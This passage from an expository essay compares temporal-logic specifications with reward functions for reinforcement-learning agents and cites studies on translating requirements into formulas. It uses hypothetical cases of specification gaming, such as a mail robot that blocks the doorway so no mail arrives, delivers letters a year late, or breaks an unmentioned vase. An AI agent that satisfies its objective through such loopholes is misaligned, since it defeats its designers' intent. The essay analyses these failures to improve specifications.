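Here a means that an automatic mode is selected, e and h are the two special conditions, and p means that manual override is permitted. The formula is syntactically correct. It is also neither contradictory nor trivial, because a trace on which no proposition is ever true satisfies it and the trace {a}, ∅, ∅, … violates it. But the trace {a, e, p}, {a, e, p}, … also satisfies it, even though e should rule out override. The formula specifies when override must be permitted but never forbids it. Adding G((e ∨ h) → ¬p) would forbid override whenever either condition holds.

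In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to translate requirements from 13 technical fields into temporal logic. Its formulas passed all three automatic checks for 86.2 per cent of the test requirements but matched the reference for only 27.8 per cent, so about two thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong by this measure. In a sample of 100 undetected errors, the most common mistake was a misplaced operator, for example (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). The general-purpose models they compared it with matched the reference even less often, but these were from the GPT-4o generation.

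Satisfiability checks become more useful when they cover several requirements at once. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, entered three requirements that contradict each other: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. Their model mistranslated the second as "no request is ever made", and the solver reported a conflict between that and the third. An engineer who looked at the conflicting formulas would have found the mistranslation. But the check can't detect impossibilities that come from the environment. F(m ∧ l) requires the robot to be in two rooms at once, which is satisfiable in LTL, so detecting that it is impossible requires a floor plan.

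Example traces can reveal subtler errors, even to a user who does not know LTL. The software works out which traces satisfy the formula, and the user only has to say which behaviour is acceptable. The difficulty is choosing which traces to show. Given two candidate formulas, a program can look for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other. Andresel and colleagues describe LLMon, a 2025 system that has a language model propose several readings of a requirement and uses such traces to help the user choose between them.

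This approach works only if one of the candidates is right. In Newcomb and Ochoa's tests, at least one of five attempts was correct for 87 to 93 per cent of the requirements, depending on the model. But four of the six models failed all five attempts at the override requirement.

Translating a formula back into English depends more on the reader. Bayat and colleagues use fixed rules to translate the formula, then ask the user to confirm the English version before their software builds a controller. The rules turn φ U ψ into "φ holds until ψ holds". A user who thinks "until" allows ψ never to hold would approve this sentence, even though the formula requires ψ to hold eventually. Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors users catch.

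A related experiment suggests that users may too readily approve faulty specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, showed 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic for a game of capture the flag. Participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether some plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. They usually recognised a valid specification, but were wrong more than half the time when a specification allowed the team to lose. Presenting the specifications in English or as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

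The task was harder than confirming a single sentence because participants had to imagine all the plans that a specification allowed. But a designer who approves a formula for a learning agent faces the same difficulty, since the agent may find any behaviour that satisfies the formula.

### Matching the reference and matching the user

The benchmark scores measure agreement with a reference formula, which may not be what a user wanted. One example in Bayat and colleagues' prompts pairs the sentence "If a holds, then from that point on b must always hold" with the formula a → G b (a and b replace the original's numbered propositions). This formula constrains b only if a holds at the first step. Many engineers would mean G(a → G b), but a translator that gave this answer would count as wrong. Leaving out the outer G ("always") was the typical human error in the study by Greenman and colleagues.

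Andresel and colleagues give similar cases. For "the system shall eventually reach a safe state", the reference formula is GF safe, but their model produced F safe, which is closer to the literal sentence. In another example, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the condition could mean that neither a nor b holds, or only that they do not both hold.

They measured how much this matters on 36 difficult sentences with Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model. The model got 18 right when they counted only the reference reading as correct, and 23 when they also accepted other plausible readings. Strict scoring can therefore understate how well a translator interprets English, but lenient scoring can overstate its usefulness, because a user normally means only one of the plausible readings. If "a and b do not hold" describes two failed brakes, choosing the wrong reading could be serious.

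The same caution applies to the 97.2 per cent score on rover commands. A program generated the commands from known formulas, and a language model then reworded them. Schön and colleagues note that instructions written by people are scarce. Real operators may give vaguer instructions, and even a perfect translation would omit whatever the operators left out.

### Are reward functions any easier to write?

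I found no study that directly compares writing rewards with writing formulas. The evidence on rewards shows that people find them difficult, but it gives no error rate to compare with the 28 or 47 per cent for formulas.

The main obstacle is the lack of an agreed correct reward to compare with. Different reward functions can lead to the same best policy, and designers often discover what they want only after watching the agent. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simplified driving task. Because no true reward was available, the study counted seven kinds of bad behaviour, such as collisions and leaving the road. Two later studies, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), judge a reward by how well it agrees with someone's ranking of example runs.

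*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how rewards were designed in ten publications on self-driving cars. Eight teams described their process, and all eight adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten publications fully described the reward and the related settings, so outsiders could not have checked the others from the text alone.

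Even published rewards can be wrong. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined a benchmark's rewards for making a simulated humanoid walk and crawl. Of 67 trained policies, nine earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward, and both human raters found all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. These results show that the benchmark's rewards were flawed, but they don't measure how often people write flawed rewards.

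The two sets of evidence also come from different stages of the work. The participants in *Little Tricky Logic* wrote first drafts and could not test them, whereas the driving teams revised their rewards after watching the results. In a fair comparison, the same people would specify the same tasks as formulas and as rewards, revise each version after seeing a trained agent, and have someone else judge the final behaviour. The comparison would need to include rare situations, because an agent trained on m → F l might go to the lab after every mailroom visit the designer watches, which would hide the mistake in the formula.

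## Can an agent satisfy a formula and still do the wrong thing?

Suppose the mail robot's detector is always right and its new formula says exactly what the author had in mind: "whenever mail arrives, eventually deliver it". Let a mean that a courier has just brought mail to the mailroom, and d that the robot hands over all the waiting mail at the lab. The formula is then

G(a → F d).

The robot can still satisfy it in ways its author would never accept.

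### Blocking the mail

If the robot parks in the mailroom doorway, the courier can't get in. No mail arrives, so a is never true, and the formula holds because it only requires a delivery after an arrival. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, describe it as a serious practical problem because it misleads people into thinking that a system they have checked is correct.

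Training can make this outcome more likely. Suppose each delivery carries a small risk that the robot falls down the stairs with the mail and never gets up. A robot that keeps delivering mail will then almost surely fall eventually, like the patrolling robot on its risky trips. The robot in the doorway satisfies the formula with probability 1, so maximising the probability of satisfaction favours that behaviour.

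A robot can satisfy G(a → F d), which requires that mail is eventually delivered whenever it arrives, by blocking the door so that no mail arrives. Checking that the formula is non-trivial does not catch this, because some traces do violate it. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) points out that vacuity often depends on the system as well as the formula. In reinforcement learning the system includes the policy, so the designer has to check for vacuity after training, for instance by counting the runs in which any mail arrived. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) audits temporal-logic-guided learning for this problem. A count would miss a robot that blocks the door only on busy days. To detect that, the designer needs to know how much mail would have arrived without the robot.

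Adding GF a rules out this behavior by requiring the trigger to keep recurring, but it also makes the robot responsible for whether the courier comes. If the post office closes, every policy violates the formula, even one that delivered every letter it could. Making GF a an assumption instead, as in GF a → G(a → F d), is worse, because the robot in the doorway makes the assumption false and so satisfies the whole formula again.

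Researchers who compute controllers from models know this difficulty. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) asks for controllers that are correct, keep their guarantees where possible even when an assumption fails, never give up, and help the environment meet the assumptions. These conditions guide the choice among controllers but aren't part of the formula. The designer of the mail robot could also define *a* by what happens at the front desk, out of the robot's reach. That would require another detector and some confidence that the robot has no other way to interfere.

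### Delivering it next year

"Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that delivers each letter a year late satisfies the formula. A time bound fixes this, as in G(a → F[0,10] d), which allows ten minutes per letter. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) uses a version of LTL in which every "until" carries such an interval.

The author now has to choose a time limit, and a reasonable one can make the formula impossible to satisfy. Suppose a crowded corridor clears with probability 0.2 each minute, and the robot delivers as soon as it does. About 89 per cent of letters arrive within ten minutes, which the lab may find acceptable, but the probability that 100 letters in a row are on time is about 0.00001. A limit of 30 minutes raises it to 0.88. On an endless run the probability is 0 under either limit, so this robot scores the same as one that never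 leaves the mailroom.

Deadlines also take memory, since counting seconds up to ten minutes adds about 600 states to the automaton. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) avoids the counting by using geometric LTL, described earlier, whose operators expire at random. With an expiry probability of 1/600 per second, the average deadline is ten minutes, but about 10 per cent of deadlines expire within the first minute and 5 per cent last longer than half an hour.

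### Breaking what the formula leaves out

Suppose a vase stands on the quickest route to the lab. The formula doesn't mention vases, so knocking the vase over satisfies the formula just as well as driving round it. If the detour would make the robot late, it can meet the deadline only by knocking the vase over.

Rewriting the formula with the same propositions can't fix this. Two runs that differ only in whether the vase breaks produce the same trace of a and d, so every formula over a and d gives both the same verdict. The author has to add a proposition v for "the vase is broken", a detector for it, and the clause G ¬v, and then do the same for everything else of value in the building. But if a cleaner breaks the vase, the run permanently violates G ¬v, and nothing the robot does afterward affects the verdict.

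The Sokoban test environment shows how much the person writing a formula has to know. An agent must reach a goal with a box in the way, and a box pushed into a corner can never be moved out. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, handle this with a hand-written proposition whose value depends on the walls around the box. It is fully true when the box is in a corner and half true when the box is against a single wall, and the formula requires it never to hold. They could write this proposition because the environment was designed to test for this side effect.

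A general clause such as "never do anything you can't undo" would be preferable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such requirements modal, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". An agent may obey this without ever going back, and may violate it even if it happened to get back through a door that was about to lock. LTL can't express this requirement, because whether a formula holds depends only on the run that took place. Some branching-time logics can express it, because they describe the tree of possible futures.

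An ordinary reward can do the same job in a known environment. The designer lists the states the agent can't return from and penalises entering them. Skalse and Abate prove that this always works for a fixed set of transition probabilities, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the requirement isn't really modal. They argue that listing these states by hand defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks for environments one doesn't know. The same objection applies to a formula with a list of forbidden states.

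### When nothing satisfies the formula

Suppose the robot must stay out of the stairwell, deliver the day's mail and visit the charging room before evening, but the charging room is locked today. Every policy now satisfies the formula with probability 0, so maximising that probability gives the robot no guidance, as on the risky trips to the lab.

The repair is to score the goals separately and rank the results. Skalse and Abate define several ranking rules for agents with more than one reward, and the rules work equally well with satisfaction probabilities. LexMax compares policies on the most important goal first and uses the next goal only to break ties. MaxSat sets a threshold for each goal and counts how many thresholds a policy reaches. Here are three made-up policies, with thresholds of 0.9 for safety, 0.8 for delivery and 0.9 for charging:

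| Policy | Safe all day | Mail delivered | Battery charged | LexMax, safety first | MaxSat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 1st | 1 goal |
| Drive carefully | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 2nd | 2 goals |
| Drive recklessly | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0 | 3rd | 1 goal |

LexMax picks the parked robot, and would do so even if careful driving were safe with probability 0.9999. MaxSat picks the careful robot but ranks the parked and reckless ones equally. A weighted sum could produce the order careful, parked, reckless, but then the author has to choose weights again. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward on states and actions ranks all policies as LexMax or MaxSat does. These rules therefore need special learning algorithms, and one exists for LexMax.

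### What each formalism can express

Reward functions cannot capture every task either. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of finite runs. For each kind, they found tasks that no reward on single transitions can capture. One is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. This task is easy to write in LTL as G north ∨ G east ∨ G south ∨ G west, if the directions are propositions.

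A second example works like the exclusive "or". Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. It should always press red in one room and blue in the other, but either room can be the red one. Let x_r and x_b be the total values of pressing red and blue in the first room, and y_r and y_b the same for the second. Both acceptable policies are optimal only if x_r + y_b and x_b + y_r equal the maximum value V. The two unacceptable policies have values x_r + y_r and x_b + y_b, which add up to 2V. Neither value can exceed V, so both equal V, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too.

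Such tasks aren't rare. When Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, nearly every setting they tried included some that no reward could express. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward, or establishes that none exists, in polynomial time. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. Another of their counterexamples is less troubling because, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes, it requires a preference between two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches.

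Reward functions also cannot, in general, express attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference by applying a concave function to the return, but Skalse and Abate prove that in general no second reward function can have the same effect. If two reward functions rank all conceivable runs in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor, which leaves the attitude to risk unchanged.

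*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares all 289 ordered pairs of 17 formalisms by the policy rankings each formalism can produce. LTL, reward machines and long-run average rewards can each express something that the other two can't.

LTL scores can jump when a policy changes slightly, as the score for G ¬s does once slips become possible, but the value of a discounted reward machine can't jump this way. Average rewards can also jump, but they are unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning of a run, as in the petrol-station example. LTL's weakness is that a run either satisfies a formula or doesn't. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy produces a single run, which scores 0 or 1, so no formula can strictly rank three such policies. An ordinary reward can rank "on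 time", "late" and "never".

The formalisms at the top of the ranking can express every objective that the lower ones can, for instance by listing the preferred order of all policies directly. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the top formalisms is practical to optimise in general. Their comparison also gives LTL more expressive power than it has in practice, because it treats every transition as an atomic proposition. Someone writing a real specification has only a few propositions and needs a detector for each.

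For the mail robot, the main things missing from LTL are these:

| What the author might want | Why an LTL formula can't say it | What can |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner is better | A run satisfies the formula or violates it | Discounted rewards, graded truth values |
| A scuffed wall is worth ten minutes saved | No exchange rate between clauses | Weighted rewards |
| At least 90 per cent of days without a late letter, and more is no better | The formula judges one run, not the share of runs | A threshold on the satisfaction probability |
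| Always be able to get back | The formula sees only what happened | Branching-time logic, modal rewards |
| Break nothing that would otherwise have survived | This compares two runs, one of which never took place | A model of what happens without the robot |

A designer can add some of these outside the formula, for example by using the formula as the constraint in a constrained MDP.

### Why write formulas anyway

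Littman and colleagues defend logic by comparing a specification to a program. The environment is the input, the policy is the output, and the same program should ideally work on every input. They give an example in which rewards fail this test. An agent has two routes to its goal. The first always passes through one bad state, such as bumping into a table. The second avoids bad states with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in one forever. The designer wants the highest chance of reaching the goal without entering a bad state, so the second route is right for every p below 1.

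Let the reward for reaching the goal be 1, the penalty for each step in a bad state be r, and the discount factor be 0.8. The first route is then worth 0.64 − 0.8r, and the second 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr. With p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 makes the agent choose the second route. With p = 0.3, no penalty does, because the expected penalty for getting stuck is larger than the penalty for the single bump. A penalty tuned in the first building would therefore produce the wrong behaviour in the other. The formula ¬b U g, "no bad state until the goal", specifies the right behaviour in both.

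Part of this advantage comes from memory, not logic. The product with the automaton records whether the agent has already visited a bad state, and a reward machine could use the same record to apply the penalty r only once. The formula would still have the advantage of not requiring the designer to choose a penalty. With the reward machine, the penalty would have to exceed 0.8p/(1 − p), which is 0.34 for p = 0.3 and 7.2 for p = 0.9, so the designer would need to know something about p.

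It is also completely rigid. With p = 0.99, it makes the agent take a route that fails permanently 99 times in 100 to avoid one certain bump into a table. The designer asked for this, but few people would still want it after seeing the odds. Littman and colleagues themselves call LTL "too unforgiving" for learning, though their complaint is about tiny errors in estimated probabilities.

Formulas also have more mundane advantages. An engineer can read one, add a clause without rebalancing the others, and test it on example traces before any training. Checking imagined traces revealed all the failures of the mail formula, which would have been harder to find in a table of numerical rewards.

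A sceptic can answer that the harder part is anticipating what could go wrong. Someone has to think of the doorway before they can write down the trace in which the robot blocks it, and of the vase before they can define a proposition for it. The formula may carry over unchanged to another building, but the labelling function doesn't, and the robot could break different things there. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It connects propositions to the robot's basic interactions with its environment and gives conditions under which a given set of propositions is enough to express a task. A designer can use such conditions to check whether the sensors support a requirement, but not whether the list of requirements is complete.

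### Refining a coarse formula

Several methods try to take some of this work off the author. AutoSpec, from Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, starts from a formula that is correct but too coarse to guide learning. It splits the task into steps of the form "reach this region while avoiding that one" and lets the agent practise. If the agent learns a step but succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec uses the recorded runs to try four changes in turn:

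1. Shrink the target to the part that agents actually reached, or enlarge the forbidden region around places where they failed.
2. Add a waypoint at the middle of the successful runs.
3. Restrict the starting region to places from which agents succeeded.
4. Add a detour through another region already in the specification.

In small tests, each designed around one kind of failure, the first change raised the success rate from 15 to 85 per cent where part of the target was a trap, and from 30 to 75 per cent where the shortest path was dangerous. The second raised it from 20 to 90 per cent, and the third from 40 to 80 per cent. On random grids of 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20 to about 60 per cent and the average time from 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec could not help with a base algorithm that spread its practice over all the steps at once, because the agent never completed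 some of them and so produced no successful runs for AutoSpec to work from.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying AutoSpec's refined formula also satisfies the original. This preserves the original requirements, but it also prevents AutoSpec from relaxing an impossible one. AutoSpec doesn't look for missing requirements either, because it refines a formula only when the agent fails to satisfy it. The robot in the doorway satisfies its formula every time, so AutoSpec wouldn't change the formula.

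### Graded truth values

Adalat and Belardinelli allow for degrees of truth by giving every proposition a value between 0 and 1. For a pole on a cart, "balanced" falls from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, so it is about 0.52 at 0.1 radians. The operators combine these values by taking the minimum or maximum, as in signal temporal logic. After each step, a monitor updates the results and gives the agent the formula's value as a reward, so the agent gets feedback long before it completes the task.

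They compared these monitors with true-or-false ones and with hand-written rewards in 12 standard environments. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measured how much of the task it completed, averaged over training. Half of the results are:

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
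| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Conveyor Belt (rescuing a vase) | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 of the 12 tasks, often by very little. It lost to the hand-written reward in nine, though some of the hand-written rewards used information that the monitors didn't have. The two largest gains are hard to interpret. For Acrobot, the graded specification gave the goal five times the weight and included an extra formula that rewarded speed. For the pendulum, the true-or-false version of "upright" required the cosine of the angle to equal exactly 1, which a moving pendulum almost never achieves.

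With graded values, whoever writes the specification has to do some of the work that logic was supposed to remove: deciding how quickly the value of "balanced" falls off and attaching a weight to each formula. Shah and colleagues add that a formula's value becomes harder to interpret as the formula grows, and that it is often useless as a reward for tasks that never end. One reason is that the value of "always" is the worst value so far, so balancing well after a bad early wobble can't raise the score.

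### Learning the formula from demonstrations

An author who can't list every requirement may still be able to demonstrate the ones she leaves out. Suppose an operator steers the robot through ten deliveries and drives round a certain rug every time. If she didn't care about the rug and crossed it on half her trips, she would avoid it all ten times with probability 1 in 1,024. The demonstrations are therefore good evidence for "never cross the rug", even if she never thought to mention it. If the rug lay somewhere she would cross on only 5 per cent of trips anyway, she would avoid it all ten times with probability 0.60, so the same demonstrations would be very weak evidence for the rule.

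The learner can find this rule only if "on the rug" is among its propositions, or if it can infer the propositions as well. Shehab and colleagues' method infers them, but it needs the expert's exact action probabilities. With only ten recorded runs, far too many formulas fit, including one that is true of every possible run and one that permits only these ten. The learner therefore needs a further preference, such as one for short formulas that rule out many runs.

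Demonstrations also record events that the operator didn't cause. Mail arrived in all ten runs, so a learner might conclude that mail must keep arriving, which happens to be the clause that stops the robot from blocking the door. If the sun was also shining in all ten runs, the learner has equally good evidence that the robot must keep the sun shining.
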